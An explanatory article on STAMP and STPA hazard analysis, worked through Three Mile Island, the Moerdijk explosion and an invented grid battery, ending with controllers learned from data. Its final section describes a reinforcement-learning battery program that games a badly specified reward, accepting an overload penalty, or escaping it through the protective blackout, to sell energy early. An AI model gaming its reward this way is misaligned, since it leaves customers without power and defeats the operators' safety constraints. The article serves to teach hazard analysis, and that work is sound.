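# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for infrastructure with machine-learning components

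## Two accounts of why complex systems have accidents

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis is a way of working out how a large engineered system could cause harm, ideally before it does. Analysts describe the system as a network of controllers (people, programs and organisations) and look for the conditions under which each controller's commands would be dangerous. The method is based on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It matters to operators of power grids, industrial plants and cloud services partly because some controllers in those systems now get their rules from training on data.

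Much of the machine learning in infrastructure produces forecasts. Grid operators have to match generation to demand continuously, so they use models trained on past consumption and weather to predict electricity demand, wind and sunshine. Weather forecasts increasingly come from learned models too. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally beside its physics-based model. Later that year California's grid operator agreed to a trial of generative AI software that analyses equipment outage reports for control-room staff. In these cases a person or another program, rather than the model, controls the physical equipment. Other models act more directly. Battery owners use learned systems to choose when to charge and discharge, and in 2018 Google gave a learned system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres, with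 human operators supervising.

Cloud services automate a good deal of their own operation, both with and without machine learning. In a USENIX article, Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running, write that AI and machine learning are now core to almost every product the company builds. They also describe a program that tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and automatically cuts the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In chemical plants and refineries, operators already spend more time supervising automation than adjusting the plant by hand. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson expects AI to make that supervision harder.

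Engineers look for hazards in plants and grids mostly with tools that are 50 to 70 years old. Most of these tools are based on the idea that an accident starts when a component breaks or a person makes a mistake, setting off a chain of events that ends in a loss. To prevent accidents, engineers therefore make the parts more reliable or put barriers between the events. Two theories, one from sociology and one from engineering, explain accidents differently.

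### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve failed, the reactor lost cooling water, and emergency pumps started up to replace it. Pressure then rose in the pressuriser, a vessel in the cooling system, while it fell in the reactor core. The operators feared that the pressuriser would fill up, which would have meant a long and expensive shutdown, so they cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do. The core overheated and more than half of it melted. Perrow counts four failures in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them on its own.

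There had been warnings. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same pumps in a similar accident in September 1977, and engineers at the company that built both reactors had written a memo about it, which sat unanswered in another department. The President's Commission on the accident saw this as a failure of communication. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), because utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year and only hindsight could show which mattered. He concluded that such accidents come from the character of the system, and that better training or equipment would reduce them but not eliminate them.

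Perrow describes a system's character by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of it than an assembly line, because a fault in one stage can turn up somewhere that seems unconnected. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect measurements also increase interactive complexity. Perrow calls a system with little of it "linear". Tight coupling is a lack of slack. Steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and the only substitutes and buffers are those the designers provided in advance, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene.

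The two properties vary independently, which gives a chart with four cells. A research report from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, sets out what Perrow thought each cell requires of the organisation in charge:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams. Central control works best. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft. The organisation needs central and local control at once. |
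| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines. Either form of control works. | Universities. Local control works best. |

Perrow expected trouble in the upper right cell. Tight coupling calls for central control because responses must be fast and coordinated, but complexity calls for local control because only the people close to the equipment have a chance of understanding an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both. He recommended redesigning, sharply shrinking or abandoning systems in this cell that could also kill hundreds of people at once.

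Power grids appear on the chart as tightly coupled, though less complex than nuclear plants. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that the coupling is tight because people use electricity the moment generators produce it, and storing it has rarely been worth the cost. Cheaper batteries have begun to change that, and operators also have some slack because they can replace one power station's output with another's. The grid is more complex than a dam. A sudden loss of generation in one region shifts the frequency of the whole interconnected network, and engineers hundreds of miles away can see the change on their instruments.

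The argument that accidents are inevitable starts from the premise that nothing people build and operate is perfect, so small failures will always occur in the design, the equipment, the procedures or the operators' actions. Engineers add alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns to contain them. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, defeat these safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them. More safeguards offer only limited help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

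"Normal" here means built into the system, and such accidents may be very rare. In *Normal Accidents*, a 2012 essay in The Montreal Review, Perrow restricts the term to cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe but failures still interact and cascade. By that test he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, and elsewhere he excludes the Bhopal gas release and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. He thinks far more accidents come from component failures that somebody could have prevented. Critics of the theory include Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* value the two properties but dispute how Perrow used them to sort whole industries.

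### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's own theory, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), starts from losses that happen although no component has broken. Her main example is software, which does not wear out. When a program contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, but they misunderstood how the plant works or overlooked a state it could get into.

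This is why Leveson separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the likelihood that a component does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from losses, and it is a property of the whole system. In an invented example, a machine-learning program runs a large battery on a local power network. It has learned to charge the battery when electricity is cheap, and does so every night without a fault. One winter, households on the same street as the battery buy electric cars and set them to charge at the same cheap hour. The combined demand overloads the transformer that supplies the street. The system is unsafe even though the program and the battery are both reliable.

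An unreliable component can also be safe. A battery that disconnects itself whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful is an unreliable source of power, but it will not overload the transformer. Whether disconnecting is safe depends on what else relies on the battery, so an engineer cannot judge its safety by inspecting only the battery. If the battery is the only backup supply for a clinic, disconnecting is dangerous.

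STAMP treats accidents as violations of safety constraints, which are rules that the system's behaviour must satisfy, such as "the load on the transformer must stay below its rated limit". When the system breaks such a rule, it enters a hazard, a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Google's engineers stress that a system can therefore remain in a hazard for weeks before anything goes wrong, perhaps because a faulty piece of code has not yet run or an alert has gone to nobody. During that time, somebody could still notice and return the system to a safe state.

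The theory still treats component failures as one of several ways a system can break its constraints. Others include flawed designs, wrong software requirements, confused operators and bad management decisions. Leveson also defines risk differently, by how well the system's controls can enforce the constraints, whereas traditional analysis combines the probability of a failure with its severity. Analysts apply the theory through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding hazards in advance, and investigators apply it after an accident through Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST).

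### The control loop

Both methods depend on the same simple model. A controller issues commands, called control actions, to the process it controls and receives feedback about the state of that process. It uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and chooses the next command based on that picture.

In the battery example, the controller is the learned program, and its control actions are commands to charge or discharge at a given power. The process is the battery together with the wires and transformer around it. Feedback comes from meters. The process model is the program's information about current conditions, such as how full the battery is, what electricity costs, and how much load the street is drawing. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call the process model a mental model.

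The loop can go wrong at any point. The controller's rule for choosing commands may be bad, the equipment that carries them out may break, or something outside may disturb the process. Leveson pays particular attention to a fourth possibility, that the process model does not match reality. The model may have been wrong from the start, because the operator was poorly trained or the program was flawed, or it may have become wrong because feedback was missing, late or mistaken. The controller can then issue a command that would be right for the state in its model but is dangerous in the actual state.

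An older body of theory lists what a controller needs before it can do its job at all. W. R. Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, laid down the requirements in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and Leveson adopted them for STAMP. Google's engineers use them as a checklist:

1. The controller must have a goal.
2. It must be able to affect the state of the system.
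3. It must be, or contain, a model of the system.
4. It must be able to find out what state the system is in.

Suppose the battery program has the goal of protecting the transformer, can reduce its charging at once, and has a good model of how load heats a transformer, but the only meter on the street measures the battery. The fourth condition then fails. The remedy is another meter, because further training will not let the program respond to cars it cannot detect.

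Real systems contain many such loops, one above another. A supervisor controls the operators, a company's managers control the supervisors, and a regulator controls the company. Each sends instructions down and receives reports back. The diagram of all these loops is the control structure. Managers and regulators also act on process models, and a regulator who knows only that a company has the right documents may have a poor model of the company.

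### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

In 2014 Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands shut down briefly to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. To restart the unit, operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone involved believed would not react with the catalyst. It did react, producing gas that raised the pressure. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. With the line closed, the gas could not escape either. The operators went on heating, the reaction sped up, and the pressure climbed faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

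Leveson argues that no safety device at Moerdijk failed before the vessels gave way. The protection system kept liquid out of the flare, as designed. The relief devices also worked, but their designers had not planned for pressure to rise so fast.

The control loop helps explain what the operators did. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots where the reaction was running away. The control room did not show how quickly the temperature was rising, and the operators, who thought the reactor was warming too slowly, added heat. They had no training for a restart and took the alarms and pressure swings to be normal for one. Engineers had set up the automatic control system for normal running, so it gave little help and did not stop the process.

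Tests had confirmed that ethylbenzene was harmless to the original catalyst, but the composition of the pellets changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, even though the new pellets had already caused similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell sites. Leveson therefore looks above the operators, to how Shell managed changes and passed on what it had learned, and to Dutch inspectors who checked mainly that the company had the right procedures on paper. She acknowledges that some of this is conjecture. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report, whose investigators focused on failures, and it doesn't explain some of the decisions she would most like to understand, such as leaving the control system without an emergency stop for a restart.

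Whether "nothing failed" is true also depends partly on what counts as a failure. Perrow counts faulty designs and procedures among the failures that can interact, so in his terms the missing sensors and inadequate instructions at Moerdijk were failures, and they combined in a plant with little slack. Leveson distinguishes a device that breaks from one that works as intended within a flawed design, and she finds mostly inadequate control at Moerdijk. It is less clear that Perrow would have called the explosion a normal accident, because he kept that term for cases in which nobody had done anything seriously wrong, and Shell had already received warnings about the catalyst.

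## The four steps of an STPA analysis, worked on a local power network

STPA applies the idea of the control loop in four steps, each using the results of the one before. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote for engineers trying the method on real projects.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose of the analysis | What people with a stake in the system value, and a rough idea of where the system ends | Losses, hazards, and safety constraints for the whole system |
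| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints, and whatever engineers know about who controls what | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback, with each controller's responsibilities |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The commands in the diagram, and the hazards | Unsafe control actions, and constraints on each controller |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions, and the diagram with sensors and equipment added | Loss scenarios, and from them new requirements, design changes and tests |

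In practice analysts move back and forth between the steps. If they find a dangerous command that leads to none of the hazards on their list, they have probably missed a hazard and should add it. They can also begin before much of the design exists, because one controller, one command and one process are enough for a first pass. Older techniques, as Leveson points out, need a fairly detailed design. Starting early matters because early choices are expensive to undo. The handbook cites an estimate by Frola and Miller that engineers make 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety while a system is still a concept. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so it may not apply exactly to a power network.

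Proper training in STPA takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research institute VTT, recommends a team led by someone who knows STPA, with at least one expert on the system under study.

The numbers in the invented battery example are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A transformer connects a local network to the wider grid and carries at most 4 megawatts (MW). On winter evenings, the homes and shops on the network use 5 MW from six o'clock until eight. The battery can deliver up to 2 MW and stores 4 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full power. The learned program that runs it earns money for the battery's owner by selling the stored energy. The battery is on the customers' side of the transformer, so each megawatt it delivers reduces the transformer's load by one megawatt.

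### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss can be anything that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Analysts list those people, ask what each of them values, and turn each answer into a loss. For the battery they might write:

- L-1: Someone dies or suffers injury.
- L-2: Customers lose power.
- L-3: The transformer or the battery suffers damage.
- L-4: The battery's owner loses income.

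Lost income belongs on the list because the method covers more than injuries and damage. Including it also lets people discuss any conflict between the owner's earnings and the customers' supply as part of the analysis. The stakeholders can rank the losses, and the ranking then applies to everything the analysts trace back to those losses.

Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system, so analysts first have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the things its designers have some control over. A nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind or move a nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, and that release is the hazard. In the battery example the system includes the battery, the program, the transformer, the meters and the network operator's control room. The weather and the customers'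 demand lie outside it. The main hazard is then:

- H-1: The transformer carries more than 4 MW. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

The labels in brackets record which losses the hazard can lead to. An overload counts as a hazard even though a transformer may survive it on a freezing night, because a transformer that is already hot may fail.

Beginners often list causes as hazards. "The battery runs empty" is a cause, and a team that wrote it down as the hazard might overlook other ways to overload the transformer, such as charging the battery while electric cars are charging too. "Unsafe transformer load" is too vague because it doesn't specify which loads are unsafe. "Customers use electricity in the evening" is not a hazard because the network exists to let them do so. Leveson and Thomas also suggest grouping the hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Unlike the handbook, Berger's guide lets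 a hazard describe a single element of the system. That may be easier for a newcomer, but it also makes it easier to list faulty parts instead of hazards.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, here that the transformer must carry no more than 4 MW. A further constraint applies if the first one fails: someone or something must detect the overload and reduce the load before the transformer overheats. Neither constraint mentions a battery, because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution at this stage can hide better ones. A network operator might prefer a larger transformer or an agreement with a big customer to use less at six o'clock.

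Berger adds a task here that the handbook leaves until step 3. Her teams first list the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, time of day and surroundings, and agree which ones to leave out. This would be worthwhile for the battery because the 5 MW figure applies to winter evenings. A team that writes that down will know to recheck its results for a public holiday or for a week when maintenance adds customers to the transformer.

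### Step 2: the control structure

In the second step analysts draw the control structure, with arrows for commands and feedback and the controllers with the most authority at the top. In words, the battery's looks like this:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operator's control room | The program | Orders to start or stop discharging | Load on the transformer, power from the battery |
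| Battery owner | The program | A goal (earn as much as possible) and limits that protect the battery | Daily earnings |
| The program | The battery | Charge or discharge at a given power | Energy left in the battery, load on the transformer |

The process, at the bottom of the diagram, consists of the battery, the wires and the transformer. Customers' demand acts on it from outside. The program also receives the market price of electricity, which enters the diagram from the side because it is neither a command nor feedback.

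Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. To determine that, it needs the speed of the wheels. If the program is responsible for keeping the transformer within its limit all evening, its process model must include the customers' demand, the energy left in the battery, and when the peak will begin and end. The table provides only some of this information. It also shows that nobody has given the program that responsibility, because the owner's goal concerns income and the owner's limits concern the battery.

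The control room's row has a second gap. Staff there can order the battery to discharge, but they receive no information about how much energy it holds, so they cannot tell whether it will last two hours or ten minutes. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram sometimes makes flaws like this obvious before any further analysis. If it doesn't, the later steps should still find them.

People new to the method tend to draw the equipment instead of the control relationships. The arrows stand for information, so a command that travels through a radio link, a server and two switches is still one arrow. Labels such as "command" or "status" are too vague to analyse, but "discharge at 1 MW" is specific enough. An arrow does not mean that the command arrives or that anyone obeys it, and later steps examine how either can fail. Mistaking a command for feedback matters less than beginners fear,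 because although step 3 will pass over the command, step 4 looks at missing and late feedback and should turn up the same problem.

A detailed diagram of a real network could have hundreds of arrows, so analysts start with a coarse one and add detail where they need it. They might draw the control room as one controller at first, and separate the engineer on shift from the alarm software only if the difference matters.

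### Step 3: four ways a command can be unsafe

Engineers would have left out any command that was dangerous in every situation, so Step 3 looks for the circumstances that make each command dangerous. An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context, and a link to a hazard. There are four types, illustrated here with the program's command to discharge the battery.

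| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The program does not command discharge while customers are using more than 4 MW. [H-1] |
| Giving the command | The program commands discharge shortly before the evening peak, when the battery holds no more energy than the peak will need. [H-1] |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program commands discharge more than a set number of minutes after demand passes 4 MW. [H-1] |
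| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The program stops discharging while customers are still using more than 4 MW. [H-1] |

The third entry leaves the number of minutes open. Leveson and Thomas do the same in their examples, writing "TBD" until engineers have worked out the figure. Here the figure would depend on how quickly the transformer heats up.

Analysts also need to consider a command's size and direction. Discharging at 0.5 MW when customers are using 5 MW still leaves 4.5 MW for the transformer, which is too much. Charging at 2 MW at that hour would raise the load to 7 MW. Charging is a separate command with its own four types of unsafe control action, including the one that caused the overnight overload in the previous section. The fourth type applies only to commands that continue over time. If the program sent separate "start" and "stop" signals, analysts would record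 the same danger as a stop signal sent too early.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Thomas illustrates the reasoning with a timeline. A controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives starts at some moment and, if it is a continuing one, lasts for some time. The proof does not cover the contexts, however. The context in the second row depends on someone in the room knowing about the evening peak, and a team unaware of it could fill in all four rows and still miss the most important danger.

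The context is also where most mistakes occur. "The program commands discharge, causing an overload" gives the result but not the circumstances, so nobody can turn it into a rule. "The program commands discharge because its reading of the battery is wrong" gives a cause, which belongs in step 4. The context should state the actual conditions at the time, regardless of what the controller's process model contains.

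Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might fail or be inadequate. Most transformers, for example, have protective equipment that disconnects them when they are overloaded. In the battery example, even if this equipment works perfectly, it saves the transformer by cutting off everybody on the network, which is loss L-2.

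Analysts then invert each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. Berger waits until the end of step 4 to do this, because she finds that doing it now adds work for little benefit. For the battery, it is worth doing at once. The second row becomes "the program must not discharge the battery shortly before the evening peak if the battery holds no more energy than the peak will need", which raises the question of how much the peak will need.

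### How much energy the battery must hold

During the peak, customers use 5 MW and the transformer can carry 4 MW. The battery has to supply the difference for two hours:

5 MW − 4 MW = 1 MW

1 MW × 2 h = 2 MWh

The battery can do this easily, since it can deliver 2 MW and stores 4 MWh when full. Suppose, though, that the price is high in the late afternoon and the program sells 3.8 MWh of a full battery before six o'clock. What remains is:

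4 MWh − 3.8 MWh = 0.2 MWh

0.2 MWh ÷ 1 MW = 0.2 h = 12 minutes

From 6:12 until 8:00 the transformer has to carry all 5 MW, a quarter more than its limit. The safety constraint is therefore that the battery must hold at least 2 MWh before the evening peak begins, plus a margin in case the peak forecast is wrong.

This still allows the program to sell half of a full battery in the afternoon. The reserved half also earns money, but only at the price between six and eight. The program could also sell everything at noon and recharge to 2 MWh by six, as long as recharging keeps the transformer within 4 MW.

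By the same arithmetic, the battery must still hold 1 MWh at seven o'clock. Otherwise, a program that started the evening with exactly 2 MWh could sell it at the full 2 MW, which would empty the battery in an hour and leave the transformer overloaded for the second hour.

### Step 4: how it could happen

Step 3 identifies which commands would be dangerous, and step 4 identifies why a controller might give them. Step 4 also covers cases in which the controller gives the right command but the hazard still occurs. Leveson and Thomas group the causes by their location in the control loop.

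| Where the trouble lies | What happens | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller has the information it needs and still chooses a dangerous command | The owner's goal rewards sales and leaves out the transformer |
| Feedback | Information is missing, wrong, late or misleading | The transformer's meter goes silent, and the program goes on using the last reading |
| Path of the command | A good command does not arrive, or arrives late or altered | A command to discharge reaches the battery 20 minutes late over a congested mobile network |
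| Controlled process | The command arrives, but the process does not respond as it should | An engineer has left the battery in maintenance mode, in which it ignores remote commands |

The first two classes explain unsafe control actions, and the other two explain why a safe command may not take effect. In the first class, Leveson and Thomas include a controller that breaks down or loses power, a bad rule for choosing commands, and a rule that no longer suits the system after a change. A learned controller adds further causes to this class because its rule comes from training data. Analysts concerned about security also ask, for each class, whether an attacker could cause the same problem.

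No component breaks in either of the following scenarios.

**The program sells the battery's energy before the network needs it.** On a winter afternoon, electricity is expensive and the battery is full. At 4:06 p.m. the program starts selling at 2 MW, and by 6:00 it has sold 3.8 MWh. All its readings are correct, and it is meeting its owner's goal of earning money. The control room staff have no reason to worry either. Customers are using 3 MW and the battery is supplying 2 MW of it, so the transformer's meter shows a load of only 1 MW. At 6:00 demand rises to 5 MW, and the staff order the battery to supply 1 MW. It does so for 12 minutes before running out. The protective equipment then disconnects the transformer, as its designers intended, and the whole network loses power.

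The owner's engineers can prevent this by giving the program the 2 MWh constraint, and the network operator can prevent it by adding a reading of the stored energy to the control room's display. Someone should also tell the owner that the network depends on the battery, because in this scenario no one has.

**The battery's own discharge triggers the stop rule.** On another evening the program satisfies the constraint, and the battery holds more than 2 MWh at six. The program has a second rule to protect the transformer, which is to discharge the battery when the transformer's meter reads more than 4 MW and to stop when the reading returns to that limit. Demand rises to 5 MW and the program discharges the battery at 1 MW. The meter now reads 4 MW, so the program stops, and the load on the transformer returns to 5 MW. The battery switches on and off all evening, and the transformer is overloaded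 whenever the battery is off.

The meter in this scenario is accurate, but it measures the load on the transformer, and the program needs the customers' consumption. While the battery is running, the two figures differ by the amount the battery supplies. The handbook gives a similar example, in which an aircraft's brake computer receives a wheel speed of zero during a landing because the anti-skid system has momentarily let the wheels lock. The computer may then stop braking as if the aircraft had come to rest. The remedy for the battery is to add its output to the meter reading, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 MW. An analyst could reasonably file this scenario under either the controller or feedback, and the choice makes little difference as long as someone records the scenario.

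Writing a scenario as a story is important because it shows how the factors combine. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in step 4 is to list single factors such as "meter failure" or "loss of power". Such a list hides this and turns the analysis into a version of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines each component in turn for ways it can fail. Most entries in Berger's table of scenarios for a driverless vehicle on an industrial site are short items of this kind, such as a failed sensor or a tag with a flat battery. In the first battery scenario, the single factors are a high price, a goal set by the owner and a missing reading on a display, none of which looks alarming alone.

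### A stricter way to write scenarios

Users have complained about step 4. Berger calls the handbook's account of it rather vague and offers a list of questions to ask about each part of the control structure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a request from users who liked the fixed wording of unsafe control actions but found the search for scenarios "ad-hoc" by comparison. He responded with a more formal procedure, in which analysts write one broad scenario for each of the four classes, look for solutions at that level, and only then go into detail.

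For the first class, the wording combines an unsafe control action with a statement that the controller's information was right. For the battery, it would read: "The program commands discharge shortly before the evening peak, when the battery holds no more energy than the peak will need. The program's reading of the stored energy is correct." The analysts then ask why a controller would do this. They can ask people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes in one project that Thomas describes. For a more thorough search, they can go through the parts of the controller in order: its responsibilities, its rule for choosing commands, its process model, the way it interprets what it receives, its operating modes and its other inputs. For the battery, the first item already gives an answer, because the program's only responsibility is to earn money.

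Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, breaks the process model down further by reusing the four types of unsafe control action. Feedback can be missing, be wrong, come too early or too late, or stop too soon or go on too long.

Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the descent engines. They probably produced a false signal when the legs unfolded high above the ground, and the software then switched the engines off about 40 metres up. The false signal was a known effect of unfolding the legs, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. For the first-class scenario, the analyst asks why the software would switch off the engines while its touchdown input correctly showed that the lander was in the air. One obvious remedy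 is a rule that the software must not do so without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the real software had no such rule, and a safety assessment based on component failures had not revealed the omission. He knew how the mission had ended when he wrote the example, so it cannot show that a team would have found the flaw beforehand.

Thomas lists projects in aviation, cars, nuclear power and software that tried the new approach over eight years. He says it revealed previously overlooked scenarios in all of them. He also reports that it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. Thomas developed the procedure himself, and his observations do not come from a controlled comparison.

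However analysts write the scenarios, each one stays linked to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss. These links remain useful after the analysis is finished. If the network operator later installs a transformer that can carry 6 MW, an engineer who finds a rule in the program reserving 2 MWh every evening can trace the rule back to H-1, see that it depended on the 4 MW limit, and work out whether the network still needs it.

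## What changes when the controller is learned from data

An engineer can trace a rule back to a hazard only if somebody wrote the rule down. In a learned program, the rules come from training. The battery program may keep 2 MWh in reserve every winter evening, although no line of its code tells it to. Reading the code will not show an engineer why it does so, or whether it will do the same next winter.

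### The control loop with a trained model in it

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. The program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and after each one the simulator returns a number called the reward. Training can take thousands to millions of these trials, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. Its aim is a rule for choosing commands that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

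r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below one, so rewards far in the future count for less. For the battery, the reward might be the money earned in each five-minute period. Anything that leaves the sum unchanged has no influence on the result, even if it matters a great deal to the people on the network.

The learned program is usually a neural network, which turns its inputs into a command by a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers used in those multiplications. The battery's network takes in the time, the price, the transformer's load and the energy left, and outputs a power level.

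STPA separates a controller's process model from its rule for choosing commands, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls the control algorithm. An engineer can find both in a hand-written program, but in a neural network both are in the same weights, without labels to tell them apart.

| Part of the loop | Hand-written program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|
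| Rule for choosing commands | Lines of code that an engineer can read | Weights that training has set |
| Process model | Named quantities, such as "energy left" and "expected length of peak" | Current readings, combined with unnamed patterns from training |
| Feedback | Current readings | Current readings, plus training data and rewards from months or years ago |
| Path of the command, and the equipment | Radio link, battery, wires, transformer | The same |

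Training data and rewards act as a kind of old feedback, showing the program how the network used to behave and what the designers valued at the time. If a meter gives one wrong reading, the next reading corrects it, but if the training data contain no hard winter, that gap stays in the weights until somebody retrains the program, however good the meters are.

This problem varies in severity among systems that use machine learning. For example, a designer could train only a forecast of evening demand and write the charging rule by hand. Engineers could then read the rule and compare each day's forecast with what customers used.

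### Retraining as a second, slower loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The battery program controls the battery, and the supplier's engineers control the program by choosing the training data, setting the reward, starting and stopping training, and releasing new versions. Their feedback consists of test results, earnings and any complaints that reach them. The program issues a command every few minutes, while the supplier's control loop might take a month to complete one cycle.

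The supplier's commands can be unsafe in the same four ways as the program's.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The supplier does not release a retrained version after evening peaks have become longer than any in the training data. [H-1] |
| Giving the command | The supplier releases a version trained only on summer data when winter peaks will arrive before the next release. [H-1] |
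| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supplier releases a version before testing it on recorded winter evenings. [H-1] |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The supplier stops a training run while the program still empties the battery before some simulated peaks. [H-1] |

The last row concerns the training run, because releasing a version is a single act with no duration.

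Drawing this loop also shows that the network operator is missing from it. The operator hears first about a new housing estate or a factory that has changed its hours, but has no channel to the supplier. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found gaps of this sort in all three of the AI systems it analysed. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected at another time, and the two groups have no way to exchange information.

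Some programs keep learning while they run, without anyone releasing a new version. The two loops then merge, and there is no release to withhold. Barrett and colleagues cover only the operating phase and leave out systems that modify their own training, so their framework gives little help here. The battery's owner could avoid this problem by requiring the weights to stay fixed between releases.

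### Three loss scenarios for the learned battery

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose the supplier trained the program on three winters in which demand rose to 5 MW at six o'clock and fell back at eight. The program duly keeps 2 MWh for the evening. Before the fourth winter many households install heat pumps, and the peak now lasts from 5:30 until 8:30. The battery has to supply:

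1 MW × 3 h = 3 MWh

The battery holds 2 MWh at 5:30 and is empty at 7:30, so the transformer carries 5 MW for the last hour. Every meter is accurate, and the battery could easily have held the extra energy.

A hand-written rule reserving 2 MWh would fail in the same way, but the engineers who derived it would have recorded a two-hour peak as an assumption, and someone could check that assumption against the meters each autumn. For a learned program, somebody has to write the assumption down separately, for example as "training covered peaks of up to two hours and 5 MW". The program's behavior outside those limits is also harder to predict. It might keep its usual reserve, as here, or do something its designers have never seen it do.

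A badly specified reward can cause an overload even when conditions match the training data exactly. Suppose the supplier has read the STPA and tries to protect the transformer by subtracting €150 from the reward for every MWh that the transformer carries above its limit. On an ordinary day, electricity sells for €300 per MWh in the afternoon and €200 in the evening. A program that keeps 2 MWh for the peak earns:

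2 × €300 + 2 × €200 = €1,000

A program that sells 3.8 MWh in the afternoon leaves the transformer 1 MW over its limit for 1.8 hours. After the penalty, it gets:

3.8 × €300 + 0.2 × €200 − 1.8 × €150 = €910

Training therefore favours keeping the reserve. But on a day when the afternoon price reaches €500, the same calculation gives €1,400 with the reserve and €1,670 without it, so the program accepts the penalty and sells early.

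The penalty fails even sooner if the simulator includes the transformer's protective equipment. If that equipment disconnects the transformer after six minutes, the blackout ends the overload and therefore the penalty. The overload amounts to only 0.1 MWh and costs the program €15, so selling early brings in €1,165 on the ordinary day, against €1,000 for the reserve.

Hobbs and colleagues deal with this by separating safety constraints from "soft" constraints. They analysed a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind another. Keeping a minimum separation is a safety constraint, which a separate system enforces. Staying out of the leading aircraft's jet wash is a soft constraint, a desirable behaviour that they use to shape the training. Passing quickly through jet wash may do no harm, whereas a collision is never acceptable. The battery's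 evening reserve is a safety constraint, so a penalty in the reward cannot be the only thing protecting it.

The supplier can also introduce a hazard by updating a system that has been working well. Suppose it retrains the program every October on the latest six months of data and sends the new version to the battery over the internet. Demand never passed 4 MW between April and September, so the overload penalty never applied in that data, and the new version keeps no reserve. Nothing goes wrong for six weeks because the evenings are mild. On the first cold evening in November, the battery is almost empty at six. The control room staff have made no other arrangements, because the battery carried every peak last winter and nobody told them that the program had changed.

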